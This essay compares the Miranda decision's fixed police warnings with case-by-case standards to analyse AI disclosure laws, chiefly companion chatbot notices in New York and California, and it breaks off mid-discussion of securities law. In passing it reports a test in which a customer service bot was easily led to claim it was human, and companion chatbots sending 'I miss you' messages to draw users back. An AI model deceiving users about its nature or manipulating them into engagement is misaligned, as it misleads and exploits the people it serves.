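# What the Miranda debate suggests about fixed and case-by-case disclosure duties for AI developers

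## The Miranda decision and the disclosures AI law requires

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) is the source of the warnings American police recite before they question someone under arrest. Until then, judges looked at everything that had happened during an interrogation to decide whether a jury could hear the confession. The decision added a fixed requirement that police give certain warnings. If they had not, the prosecution could not use the suspect's statement to prove its case, however calm the conversation had been.

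Legislators who write disclosure duties for artificial intelligence can name a situation in advance and prescribe a notice for it, or they can forbid deception in general terms and let a court decide later whether a particular silence was deceptive. The justices in Miranda argued over a similar choice and split five to four, and American police have worked under the result for sixty years.

### The case and the decision

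Phoenix police arrested Ernesto Miranda at his home on March 13, 1963, and took him to a police station, where the complaining witness identified him. Two officers then questioned him in an interrogation room and came out two hours later with a signed confession. A typed paragraph at the top said that he had confessed voluntarily and "with full knowledge of my legal rights". One officer testified that he had read this paragraph to Miranda, but apparently only after Miranda had confessed aloud. The officers admitted at trial that they had not told him he could have a lawyer present. The jury convicted him of kidnapping and rape, and he received concurrent sentences of 20 to 30 years. The Arizona Supreme Court upheld the conviction, giving great weight to the fact that he had never asked for a lawyer.

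Before Miranda, courts applied the voluntariness test, which the Supreme Court had developed since 1936 from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A court excluded a confession if the police had overborne the suspect's will, which it judged from all the facts together, or the "totality of the circumstances." In his Miranda dissent, Justice John Marshall Harlan surveyed the cases and counted somewhat more than 30 full opinions. Judges had considered threats, lack of food or sleep, the length of the questioning, access to a lawyer or friends, the legality of the detention, and the suspect's own weaknesses. Harlan wrote that, apart from direct physical coercion, no single failing or fixed combination of failings guaranteed exclusion.

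Two of his examples illustrate the range. In *Stroble v. California* (1952), the police kicked and threatened a suspect after his arrest, questioned him a little later for two hours, and kept him from a lawyer who was trying to see him. The Court admitted the confession. In *Haynes v. Washington* (1963), the police held a man for some 16 hours or more without any warning and indicated that he could contact his wife or a lawyer once he confessed. The Court excluded that confession by five votes to four.

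Miranda would probably have lost under this test. The U.S. Supreme Court conceded as much when it wrote that it might not find the confessions before it "involuntary in traditional terms". It had taken up his case together with three others because lower courts disagreed about a decision of 1964, *Escobedo v. Illinois*, in which it had thrown out the confession of a man whose requests for his lawyer the police had refused. The companion cases differed a good deal from Miranda's:

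- Michael Vignera confessed to robbing a Brooklyn dress shop. When his lawyer asked the detective at trial whether he had warned Vignera of his right to counsel, the judge sustained an objection to the question.
- Carl Westover did receive warnings, from agents of the FBI. By then he had spent more than 14 hours in the custody of Kansas City police, who had questioned him at length without any warning that the record shows.
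- Roy Stewart confessed to a fatal robbery in Los Angeles in the ninth interrogation over five days. Nothing in the record showed whether anyone had advised him of his rights.

The Court ruled for all four men. Its holding applies to custodial interrogation, which it defined as questioning that officers start after taking a person into custody or otherwise depriving him of his freedom "in any significant way". Before this questioning, the police must tell the person four things: that he has the right to remain silent, that the prosecution can use what he says against him in court, that he has the right to have a lawyer present, and that he will get a lawyer free if he cannot afford one. If he then says he wants to remain silent, the questioning must stop. If he asks for a lawyer, it must stop until the lawyer is there.

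A suspect may also waive these rights, but the waiver must be voluntary, knowing and intelligent. Under the 1966 opinion, the government had a heavy burden to prove a waiver, and neither silence after the warnings nor an eventual confession counted as proof. Later decisions have eased that burden. Since 2010, courts may infer a waiver when a suspect understood the warnings and then chose to talk.

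A prosecutor who cannot show that the police gave the warnings and obtained a waiver may not use the suspect's statement to prove guilt, whether it was a full confession or a story the suspect hoped would clear him. The Court allowed Congress or a state to substitute another procedure if it was at least as effective in telling suspects of their right to silence and letting them use it. Arizona retried Miranda in 1967 without the confession and convicted him again.

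Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote the majority opinion, which Justices Hugo Black, William O. Douglas, William Brennan and Abe Fortas joined. Their central premise was that questioning in custody puts pressure on anyone, so a suspect needs protection before it begins. Justice Tom Clark, writing alone, dissented in three of the cases and agreed with the outcome in Roy Stewart's. He would have kept the totality test but put the burden of proof on the state when a warning was missing. Harlan dissented with Justices Potter Stewart and Byron White, arguing mainly that due process already gave judges a workable test. White also wrote a dissent, which Harlan and Justice Stewart joined, attacking the historical and factual basis of the new requirements.

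### Rules, standards and triggers

Legal theorists would describe the change as a move from a standard to a rule. A rule's content is fixed in advance, so applying it mostly means finding facts. A ban on serving alcohol to anyone under 21 is a rule, and the bartender only has to check a date of birth. Under a standard, whoever applies the law works out its content in each case. A ban on serving anyone who is visibly drunk is a standard, because the bartender has to use judgment and a court may later disagree. The age limit is also a *bright-line rule*, because the bartender can tell which side of it a customer falls on before pouring the drink. The voluntariness test was a standard, and officers learned whether they had gone too far only when a judge ruled on what they had done.

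The trigger is the defined situation that brings a duty into force. For example, drivers behind a school bus have a duty to stop only when the bus has stopped and is flashing its red lights. The trigger in Miranda has two parts, custody and interrogation, and both must be present. An arrested man who confesses before anyone has asked him anything therefore cannot object that he was not warned.

A *prophylactic rule* demands more than the underlying right or duty does, in order to prevent violations that are hard to detect. For example, students have a duty not to cheat in exams. A phone that stays switched off in a pocket does not help anyone cheat, but the teacher cannot see who has looked at a screen, so some schools ban all phones from the exam hall. The ban is over-inclusive, meaning that it also catches students who had no intention of cheating.

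Warren called the warnings "procedural safeguards" and "protective devices". The word "prophylactic" came from later cases. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vega v. Tekoh* (2022), Justice Samuel Alito listed twenty opinions that had applied it to the Miranda rules. The earliest on his list is *Michigan v. Payne*, a 1973 case about sentencing after a retrial.

The label began to matter a year later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michigan v. Tucker* (1974). Police in Pontiac, Michigan, had questioned a rape suspect without telling him that he could have a lawyer at no cost. He named a friend as his alibi, but the friend's account incriminated him. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the officers had compelled nobody and had departed only from "prophylactic standards", so the friend's testimony could be used as evidence. He also counted in the officers' favor that they had questioned the suspect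 before the Miranda decision, when they had no reason to know of the fourth warning. *Tucker* is therefore a weaker authority for the general point than its language suggests, though later decisions extended the distinction.

The remedy depends on whether a confession was involuntary or only unwarned. Prosecutors may not use an involuntary confession at trial for any purpose, but they may use a voluntary, unwarned one to contradict a defendant who testifies to a different story. In Vega, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a suspect cannot sue an officer for damages merely because the officer gave no warnings. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by two colleagues, dissented, arguing that a protection that binds the police and that Congress cannot repeal is a right "secured by the Constitution" and should carry the ordinary remedy. Both sides assumed that the older voluntariness standard still applies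 alongside the Miranda rule.

### Two families of AI disclosure

AI laws require two kinds of disclosure. *User-facing disclosures* go to the person dealing with an AI system, and the most common is a notice that the system is not human. *Developer disclosures* go from an AI company to regulators or the public, and cover topics such as how the company tests its models and what has gone wrong with them.

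The law firm DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) reports that in New Jersey, anyone who uses a bot to communicate with a person about the sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate must say so clearly and conspicuously at the start of the interaction. This user-facing duty is close to the Miranda pattern because the situation, message and timing are all prescribed, and the duty does not depend on what the particular customer already knew.

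Other states use different triggers. Maine's law covers all trade and commerce with consumers but requires notice only where a bot may mislead them into thinking it is human. In Utah, a seller that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the customer asks, unless the seller has already done so conspicuously. A second Utah law requires certain state-regulated professionals to give notice at the start of high-risk interactions, even if nobody asks. California's law on commercial bots applies only where the bot's user intends to mislead another person about its artificial identity in order to deceive that person about the content of the communication and encourage the transaction. The Colorado AI Act, as DLA Piper summarized it in January 2026, covers AI systems that play a part in consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and requires no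 notice where it would be obvious to a reasonable person that they are interacting with an AI system.

Several of these laws thus combine rules with standards. They mostly read like rules, but "may mislead" and "obvious to a reasonable person" are the language of standards.

All of these laws supplement a more general duty, as the Miranda warnings do. The Federal Trade Commission Act and state consumer protection laws bar deceptive commercial practices. DLA Piper reads them to require a business to disclose a chatbot only when its presence is unexpected and material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about a product. A company in New Jersey can comply with the state's notice law and still deceive its customers in some other way, just as an officer can read all four warnings and then extract an involuntary confession.

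Some user-facing laws have little to do with commerce. New York and California require certain notices from *companion chatbots*, AI systems for sustained, personal, human-like conversation, though each statute defines the term differently. Utah has a law on mental health chatbots. Legislators were less concerned about misleading sales than about other harm that such conversations might do.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the current example of a law in the developer family. It requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to publish a framework explaining how they manage the risk of catastrophic harm and to report critical safety incidents to the state. These disclosures go to a government office or to whoever reads the company's website, rather than being given as a warning at the start of a conversation. The event that triggers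 one may happen inside the company, where no outsider has witnessed it.

### How far police warnings and AI disclosures are alike

The plainest difference is that Miranda binds the state, while AI disclosure laws mostly bind private firms. Miranda protects people in government custody and their Fifth Amendment privilege not to be compelled to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case. The interests that AI disclosure laws protect come from statutes, such as the interest in not being deceived while shopping or in knowing that a company has a plan for a dangerous failure. A legislature can repeal a chatbot notice requirement it thinks is useless. Congress tried in 1968 to replace the Miranda rules with the old voluntariness test, but the Supreme Court held in 2000 that it could not.

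Miranda and commercial chatbot laws also differ in what must follow a disclosure. The Miranda warnings inform a suspect of rights he can use immediately, and the officers must respect his choice. Warren wrote that a single warning from the interrogators would not be enough for the people who most needed to know their rights, so he added the right to have a lawyer in the room. The chatbot laws that DLA Piper surveys require nothing comparable. A customer who learns that she is talking to software decides for herself what to do about it. She may need less protection, though, because unlike a suspect in an interrogation room, she can end the conversation.

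The sanctions are enforced in different ways. In an existing criminal case, the prosecutor wants to use the statement, the defense objects, and the judge has to rule, so the question of the warnings tends to come up without a new proceeding. Excluding the statement also takes away what the police gained by omitting the warnings. A business that omits a chatbot notice has usually made its sale by the time anyone notices, and it can keep the money unless someone brings a claim. Maine has made such claims easier, since plaintiffs there need not prove that the bot misled or injured anyone, but someone outside the company still has to bring them. SB 53 likewise relies on civil penalties, which the state's attorney general has to seek.

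Chatbots also vary more than interrogations do. Warren said his four cases shared the same "salient features", in that each involved a person alone with the police, cut off from outside help, who incriminated himself without full warnings. He may have overstated the uniformity of police work. White cited a survey of 399 cases in one city, in which almost half of the interrogations had lasted less than 30 minutes. But short and long interrogations still involve the same parties and the same stakes. A bot that answers questions about a sofa, a system that helps to screen loan applicants and a companion that someone talks to every night have much less in common. Their users also differ in how much they already know, so one may learn something important from a notice that is no use to another. Developer disclosures differ even more from police warnings, because the reader may be a specialist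 with time to study the document and is seldom the person whom an accident would hurt.

In both police interrogation and AI disclosure, the party that must give the warning often gains if the listener ignores it. The police want a confession. One interrogation manual that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted advised officers to concede the right to silence, because this makes the interrogator look fair, and then to remark that an innocent man would have nothing to hide. A seller whose bot passes for an attentive human assistant has a similar reason to prefer an accurate but forgettable notice, and a developer that has to report a safety incident may likewise hope that the report gets little attention. Many businesses lose nothing by labeling a bot, and some officers would rather have a confession that no court will throw out. But a legislature cannot count on whoever must give a warning to make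 it memorable.

The same party usually holds most of the evidence. In 1966 an interrogation typically left no record beyond the officers' memories and whatever the suspect had signed. Miranda's own history shows how unreliable that record could be. When he was tried for an unrelated robbery, to which he had confessed during the same interrogation, one officer testified that he had not told Miranda that his words could be used against him, and the other testified that they had both told him so. Warren reasoned that the state should have to prove it gave the warnings, because it creates the isolation and has the only means of producing corroborated evidence about them.

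AI companies are in a comparable position, especially when the disclosures come from developers rather than chatbots. A chatbot user can take a screenshot of the conversation, but she cannot see how the company set up the bot, what other customers saw, or why someone decided to give it a human name. That is a problem for a law like California's bot statute, which depends on the company's intent, and DLA Piper remarks that the facts it requires may often be hard to prove. If a developer never reports a dangerous malfunction in an internal test, there may be no screenshot and no one in the position of a suspect or customer to describe what happened, and the regulator may not know to ask.

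## The case for fixed warnings triggered by a defined situation

Warren could not open interrogation rooms to outsiders, so he required the police to give warnings there that a judge could verify later. His argument for the warnings has several premises, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others. A legislator might agree, for example, that it is easy to prove a warning was given and still doubt that it helps anyone resist pressure. Companion chatbot laws are a good test of these premises for AI because several of the laws specify what a notice must convey and when it must appear.

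### What New York and California require

New York's law, in force since November 5, 2025, is the simpler of the two. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires an operator to give a clear and conspicuous notice at the beginning of any AI companion interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice may be spoken or written, and must state that the user is not communicating with a human.

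The operator chooses the wording, but an earlier bill on the New York State Senate's website would have dictated that too. It prescribed a statement that the companion was a computer program and could not feel human emotion. If written, the statement had to appear in bold capitals of at least sixteen-point type. Warren specified what the police had to convey but not the exact words, asking that they use "clear and unequivocal terms".

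The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) combines a rule for minors with a standard for adults. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the user is interacting with AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The operator must notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing the chatbot was human.

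The bill started out closer to New York's. Its March 2025 version required a notice for every user at the start of every interaction and every three hours after that, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2025). The legislature replaced this requirement with the reasonable-person test in amendments of September 4. Sacha Haworth, who directs the advocacy group Tech Oversight California, then withdrew the group's support. Haworth (2025) wrote in *SB 243 Remove Support* that the amendments "sharply dial back notifications for users". She had other complaints, including the loss of independent audits.

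Bargaining explains the change better than any theory of legal form. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that several industry groups, after winning concessions, came to back SB 243 as an alternative to a stricter bill on children's use of companions. The sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, said he would have liked the strongest possible protections but needed a bill the legislature would pass and the governor would sign.

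*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026. All twelve require a clear disclosure that the user is dealing with AI. Some require it only at the start, others repeatedly or continuously, and several are stricter for minors.

### What the listener already knows

Many suspects know that they can stay silent, just as most people who open ChatGPT know that it is software. Warren required the warning regardless of what a suspect already knew. He wrote that a court's assessment of whether a particular suspect understood his rights, based on his age, education, intelligence and earlier dealings with the authorities, "can never be more than speculation", while a warning "is a clearcut fact".

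In a footnote, he cited the Supreme Court's experience with *Betts v. Brady* (1942), which had left judges to decide case by case whether special circumstances entitled a poor defendant to a lawyer at trial. The Court had abandoned that inquiry in 1963, when it held that poor defendants facing felony charges were entitled to a lawyer.

Warren allowed a small exception for suspects whom the police know to have a lawyer already or ample money to hire one. The police need not tell them about the right to a free lawyer. If there was any doubt, the U.S. Supreme Court wanted the warning given, because giving it was too simple to justify a later inquiry into what the suspect could have afforded.

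California's reasonable-person test avoids part of this criticism because it depends on what an ordinary user of the chatbot would believe, so nobody has to guess what a particular user believed. But the answer can still be hard to know in advance. In a note to clients, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law firm Skadden points out that the statute does not clarify how to apply the test. Because users can sue, Skadden suggests that companies may want to give the notice even if they believe many consumers will realize they are not talking to a human. This is much the same reasoning as Warren's footnote, with a company in the position of the police. The standard may therefore lead cautious firms to give nearly the same notices as they would under a rule, with the added expense of legal advice.

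The test also misses some people who are more easily misled than a reasonable person. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) retells press reports about a Belgian man who sought refuge from his climate anxiety in a chatbot called Eliza, came to believe that Eliza was a real person, and eventually killed himself. If an ordinary user would have recognized Eliza as software, California's test for adults would not require an operator to notify someone in his position, though New York's rule would still require a notice every day. Nobody can say whether a notice would have helped him, but Warren's worry about the suspect who does not know his rights also applies to users who are easily misled.

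Whether police had given a warning was less "clearcut" in 1966 than Warren suggested, as the conflicting testimony of Miranda's two interrogators shows. His premise is stronger for software, because an operator can log when each notice appeared on each screen. A complete log would leave little room for dispute in court about whether the user got the notice.

California gives up some of this advantage in its rule for minors. The content and interval are fixed, but the trigger depends on what the operator knew about the user's age. Haworth objected that history had shown operators could easily ignore a requirement of "actual knowledge". A court may also have to reconstruct what a company knew, the kind of inquiry Warren wanted to avoid. New York avoids this problem because its notice goes to users of every age. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Georgia require providers to use commercially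 reasonable methods to estimate age, though Georgia limits the duty. This makes it harder for a provider to benefit from not checking users' ages, but someone still has to decide which methods are reasonable.

### What a warning costs

Warren called the warning a "simple" expedient and gave its simplicity as a reason not to ask who needed it. If a warning takes almost no effort to give, giving it to everyone is easier than finding out who already knows what it says.

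In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the two approaches more generally. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out their content in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding what to do and for those judging past conduct. A rule is therefore a better investment when the same situation comes up often. To use invented figures, suppose that a detailed notice rule costs $500,000 more to draft than a general ban on misleading people, and saves $50 in legal advice and court time each time someone applies it. The rule pays for itself after 10,000 applications, so it would not be worth drafting for a situation that arises twice a year.

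Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule whose requirements they can easily learn than to anticipate how a court will later apply a standard. An officer about to question a suspect can remember four warnings, but is less likely to predict how a judge will weigh the length of the interview against the suspect's schooling.

On Kaplow's account, the advantage of a rule depends on how often someone has to work out what the law requires. Chatbots have the same kind of conversation millions of times a day, but that number overstates the advantage. A police officer has to apply the law at each interrogation, whereas a chatbot company decides once how its product will announce itself, and the software then repeats the notice. The number of legal decisions therefore depends on the number of companies, products, states and disputes. It is much smaller than the number of chats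 but still large, and small companies may have no lawyer to ask.

Companies do not consistently prefer one form of law. Aodhan Downey of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained to Lima-Strong that the stricter California bill contained "subjective" standards that could bring a wave of litigation. He was more favorable about SB 243, in which the legislature had just replaced a fixed notice for everyone with a reasonable-person test. Companies evidently object less to a standard when it also narrows their duty.

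A fixed duty can be detailed. Kaplow treated a law's level of detail as a separate question from when its content is decided, and California's definition of a companion chatbot illustrates the difference. It excludes a video game bot, for instance, if the bot is limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The legislature set this exclusion in advance, as with any rule, to make the definition less over-inclusive. But each exclusion also adds wording that companies and courts may have to interpret. Even New York's short text leaves a gap. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law does not specify how to tell when one interaction ends and another begins, which matters for counting the three hours.

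The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model for state legislatures, written for three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay. It fixes when notices must appear and sets minimum requirements for language and type size. It then directs the attorney general, or another suitable official, to write regulations on form and content and to publish an example template. A company that used the template would need little legal advice about the wording, and the official could revise it without waiting for the legislature.

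Failing to show a required notice can be expensive, even if showing it costs little. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents of SB 243 warned that private lawsuits would expose operators to liability for "trivial violations", such as a glitch that stopped the three-hour notice from appearing. California kept the private lawsuits, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation for a person who has suffered an injury in fact. If a fault suppressed one notice for 10,000 minors and each could prove such an injury, the damages would total at least $10 million.

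That risk comes from the remedy, which a legislature can choose separately from the duty to warn. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The model bill allows private suits but caps statutory damages at $5,000 for all of a provider's notice violations combined, unless the user's actual damages are greater.

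Notices also burden users by interrupting them. In a conversation of three and a half hours, New York requires two notices and the model bill requires four. Warren did not have to worry much about this, because a suspect has every reason to listen when he hears the warnings. Someone who chats with an AI companion every evening may come to dismiss the notice as she would a cookie banner, though only experiments can settle whether this happens.

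### More than information

Warren thought suspects who were unaware of their rights needed to hear about them, but "more important", in his view, was that the warning helped to overcome the pressure of the interrogation itself. He thought that people of ordinary intelligence also gave in when an interrogator implied that the questioning would go on until they confessed, or that silence would look bad to a jury. The warning would show a suspect that his interrogators were prepared to recognize his right to silence if he used it, which he might doubt even if he knew he had the right.

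Supporters of New York's notice requirement make a similar claim about people who know they are talking to software. Assemblymember Alex Bores said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that users still begin to respond to it as they would to a person. He argued that a reminder interrupts the process by which some of them become emotionally attached. Governor Kathy Hochul was particularly concerned about teenagers who look to chatbots for emotional support. WSHU (2025) reports her concern that the systems store users' preferences and are designed to keep them engaged. Her announcement, carried in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use".

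The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on the same idea when SB 243 still had a fixed notice for everyone. Trade groups had argued that reminders were unnecessary for general-purpose models, which users were much less likely to mistake for humans. The committee replied that the bill was about the psychological consequences of intense relationships with chatbots, not about tricking users into thinking a chatbot was human. On this view, a user should be reminded even if she already knows she is talking to a chatbot. The reasonable-person test that the legislature later adopted makes little sense for this purpose, because it removes the notice for adults who are not misled, however attached they have become.

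Advocates have therefore borrowed the form of Warren's argument, but some of its force depends on conditions in the police station. A suspect often feels pressure because he falsely believes that he must answer or that refusing will go badly for him, and the warning corrects that belief. A person can be drawn to an AI companion without believing anything false. The committee itself mentions a woman who told ChatGPT to play a neglectful boyfriend and then fell in love with it. She presumably knew that software was playing the part, since she had written it, so a reminder might have broken the mood but would not have corrected a false belief.

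Police who give the warning must also stop questioning a suspect who chooses silence. But the operator of a companion chatbot can display New York's notice and then let the chatbot immediately resume telling the user that it loves them. The committee described chatbots that send messages such as "I miss you" to users who have stopped responding. Earlier versions of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging increased engagement, but the enacted text does not include that duty.

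Some legislators have tried to keep the companion from contradicting the notice. Washington requires providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human. In 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill with a broader ban for users under 18, covering any output that suggests the AI is human, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild.

Warren's second warning, that anything the suspect says can and will be used against him, has no counterpart in New York's notice. Warren intended it to help the suspect understand what he would give up by talking, and to make him more aware that he was not among people "acting solely in his interest". "You are not communicating with a human" serves neither purpose. A closer equivalent would explain that the operator may keep what the user writes, or that it earns more if she stays longer. California's reminder to minors goes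 a little further than New York's notice because it suggests that they take a break.

The interval also poses a practical problem. The Assembly committee cited a statistics website's figure that the average user of Character.AI, a popular companion service, spends about two hours a day on it. The figure may be rough, but if it is roughly right, the average user would see New York's opening notice each day and never reach the three-hour repeat. The heaviest users, who may be the most at risk, would still see the repeat. Bores's argument about interrupting an attachment as it forms seems to require more frequent notices, like the hourly ones in the model bill.

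### Who has to ask and who has to prove it

Warren held that the police must offer a lawyer whether or not the suspect asks for one. He quoted the California Supreme Court's observation that the defendant who does not ask "is the very defendant who most needs counsel". A duty that depended on a request would favor people whose sophistication or status led them to ask.

This premise also applies well to chatbots that may pass for people. Utah's consumer law lets a seller wait until the customer asks, which helps customers who are already suspicious, but someone who takes the bot for an employee has no reason to ask. Even a customer who asks may not get a true answer. The Assembly committee describes a test by *WIRED* of a customer service bot from Bland AI, in a mock call from a dermatology office. Although the bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, the testers easily got it to claim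 that it was human.

Winters and colleagues' model bill would require a notice before the chatbot generates any output and every hour thereafter, and also each time a user asks whether it is a real person. They would apply this requirement to all chatbots, arguing that adults as well as children have been seriously harmed.

A fixed notice on a companion app does little to put naive users on a level with sophisticated ones, because a person who downloads a product advertised as an AI companion usually knows it is an AI before the first conversation. The bots most likely to be mistaken for people are often those that respond on behalf of a business, but nearly all the companion laws exempt bots used for business purposes. Those bots fall under the commercial laws instead, only some of which require a fixed notice.

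Miranda also put the burden of proof on the government, which controlled the interrogation. A chatbot operator has similar control over its conversations, and probably better records than any police department had in 1966. Yet California requires a user who sues to show that the violation caused her an injury in fact. Even if she can prove that the three-hour reminder never appeared, it is hard to see how she could show what she would have done after reading it. Defendants do not face this problem under Miranda, because a judge who excludes an unwarned statement does not ask whether the suspect would have kept quiet if warned.

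The model bill comes closer to Warren's position. It would count any violation of its notice requirements as an injury in fact, so a user could sue without proving further harm, and it would entitle her to download her own chat logs in a readable format. But this right covers only logs the provider has retained, so if the provider has deleted them, she may have no evidence that the notice was missing. Warren dealt with the same difficulty by quoting an earlier decision that "presuming waiver from a silent record is impermissible", so any gap in the record counted against the police.

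## The case for judging disclosure by the circumstances

Not all the dissenters on the U.S. Supreme Court objected to warnings themselves. Harlan thought it only a minor obstruction to tell a suspect that he could stay silent and that a court might hear what he said. He expected the harm to come from the other new rules, which required police to obtain an express waiver, stop whenever the suspect balked, and offer him a lawyer who would probably end the interview. A notice that someone is talking to software is closer to the warnings Harlan could have accepted. But the dissenters also argued that the Court knew too little to fix a rule and that any fixed rule would fit many cases badly, and both arguments apply even to a warning that obstructs very little.

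### Too far on too little

Clark complained that the majority opinion "goes too far on too little". He saw "an almost total lack of empirical knowledge" about how comparable requirements worked in practice. The interrogation manuals the majority cited, he said, were written by professors and some police officers, and nothing in the record showed that any police department had officially adopted one. He considered the majority's examples of brutality rare exceptions among the thousands of cases in the law reports each year.

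The majority had also pointed to the FBI, which already gave warnings and still solved crimes. Clark read the government's description of this practice more closely and found that agents told suspects about a right to counsel, but apparently not about a right to have counsel present during questioning, and said free counsel was available from a judge. So even in the majority's best example, the FBI had not tested the rule that every police force would now have to follow.

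Harlan similarly wrote that evidence on the role of confessions was "notoriously incomplete" and that nobody could accurately predict how much the decision would hurt law enforcement. He called the new rules a "hazardous experimentation". A harm that nobody can predict may also turn out to be small, but Harlan answered that whoever wanted to impose the rules on every state and county first had to show that they were plainly desirable.

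Clark preferred what he called the "more pliable" dictates of due process. A judge would weigh a missing warning along with the other circumstances, but the state would have to prove that the suspect had knowingly waived counsel or that the confession was clearly voluntary. He thought it would be "soon enough to go further" once the Court could better judge the effects.

Much the same complaint applies to AI notice laws. No one has shown that attachment to a chatbot begins after the three hours in New York's law or the one hour in Winters and colleagues' model bill. A legislator who shares Clark's caution might prefer to ban deception in general terms and wait for evidence.

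However, Clark could recommend the voluntariness test because judges had used it for thirty years and were, as he said, accustomed to administering it. This legislator lacks that advantage, since California's reasonable-person test for companion chatbots dates only from January 2026. Thin evidence is therefore a reason for caution about both fixed and case-by-case AI laws. It favors a case-by-case standard only where that standard has its own history, as the general ban on deceptive commerce does.

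### Fitting the duty to the case

Harlan praised the old test more warmly than Clark did. He called it "elaborate, sophisticated, and sensitive", and valued its ability to respond to "the endless mutations of fact". He admitted it did not give strict certainty, but he thought the same was true of many constitutional principles, and that disagreement usually stayed within a "borderland of close cases where it matters least".

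Harlan tried to show this with Miranda's own case. Miranda was 23, poor, and had finished half of the ninth grade. A doctor had found an emotional illness "of the schizophrenic type" but also reported that he was alert and of normal intelligence. The police questioned him briefly, in the daytime, without force, threats or promises. They had little evidence apart from the victim's identifications, a kind of evidence Harlan thought was often unreliable. Harlan saw no unfairness in the questioning and little risk of injustice, and found it astonishing that the Constitution should require excluding the confession.

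White objected that the new rule would "operate indiscriminately". He said it would treat a professional criminal like someone who had committed a crime in a moment of passion. It would slow the police in espionage cases and in kidnappings, when the victim might still be alive. In organized crime, the lawyer who came to the station might also represent the suspect's associates, and would keep the suspect from talking even if he wanted to cooperate.

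In a footnote, White also challenged Warren's reason for requiring a warning in every case, which was that a court can only speculate about what a suspect already knows. White cited two pending cases in which the suspects were a Secret Service agent and a former police officer. Nobody could seriously doubt that these men knew their rights, but the police's claim to have warned them might well be disputed.

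Like the former police officer, a programmer who asks a coding tool to find a bug gains nothing from the required disclosure, because she already knows the tool is not human. A law that requires the same disclosure for her and for a lonely teenager with an AI companion is over-inclusive in the way White described. The harm is smaller, though, because the programmer loses only a second or two, while White feared that a killer would go free.

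### The record of the voluntariness test

Harlan's own survey of the Supreme Court's thirty-odd confession opinions weakens his argument for the old test. Apart from physical coercion, no fixed set of facts had settled the outcome, and the Court had never given "voluntary" a single meaning. It first focused mainly on whether confessions were reliable, then on whether the police had behaved fairly and legally, and later on the suspect's state of mind. Harlan wrote that summarizing the cases would be of little use because the standard kept changing, usually toward excluding more confessions. A detective had little hope of applying the cases during an interrogation if a Supreme Court justice could not usefully summarize them.

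*Haynes v. Washington* (1963) is awkward for his idea of a narrow borderland. Four of the nine justices would have admitted Haynes's confession, although the police had given him no warnings and were holding him in violation of state law. If a case with those facts was close, the borderland was wide. Clark quoted the majority opinion in *Haynes* to support the old test, but in the same passage the Court conceded that the line between proper and improper pressure is "at best, a difficult one to draw".

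It is also unclear whether close cases matter least. Harlan presumably meant that when the arguments are almost evenly balanced, a mistake in either direction does little injustice. That is a reasonable view of the final ruling, but it does not help an officer who has to decide during the interview whether to go on, or a defendant whose conviction depends on the confession.

Even in Miranda's case, where Harlan found the facts plain, Warren read the same record and stressed that Miranda was poor and seriously disturbed. A test that weighs all the circumstances lets each judge decide how much an illness or an unfinished education should count, so two conscientious judges may never agree.

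Harlan has a point here, because the Supreme Court mostly takes cases on which other judges have disagreed, so thirty difficult opinions do not show that thousands of routine rulings were erratic. He believed the lower courts were growing more familiar with the test. But he also suspected they had often tolerated more pressure than the Supreme Court did, which suggests that a standard can become stricter in the leading opinions without becoming as strict in ordinary courtrooms.

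### Two bright lines in securities law

Corporate disclosure law supports the dissenters better, because the Supreme Court has twice refused to replace a standard with a bright-line rule there. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 forbids companies to make untrue statements of material fact, or to omit material facts needed to keep their statements from being misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

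In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to merger talks. Basic Incorporated made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. Its executives began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978, its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

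Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the parties reach an "agreement in principle" on price and structure, and that it could deny earlier talks without breaking the rule. Lower courts that accepted this view had worried that news of tentative talks would give investors false hopes. Justice Harry Blackmun quoted another court's remark that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". The lower courts had also wanted to protect the secrecy of negotiations. Blackmun thought secrecy might affect when a company has to speak, but it could not make the talks any less important to someone deciding whether to sell.

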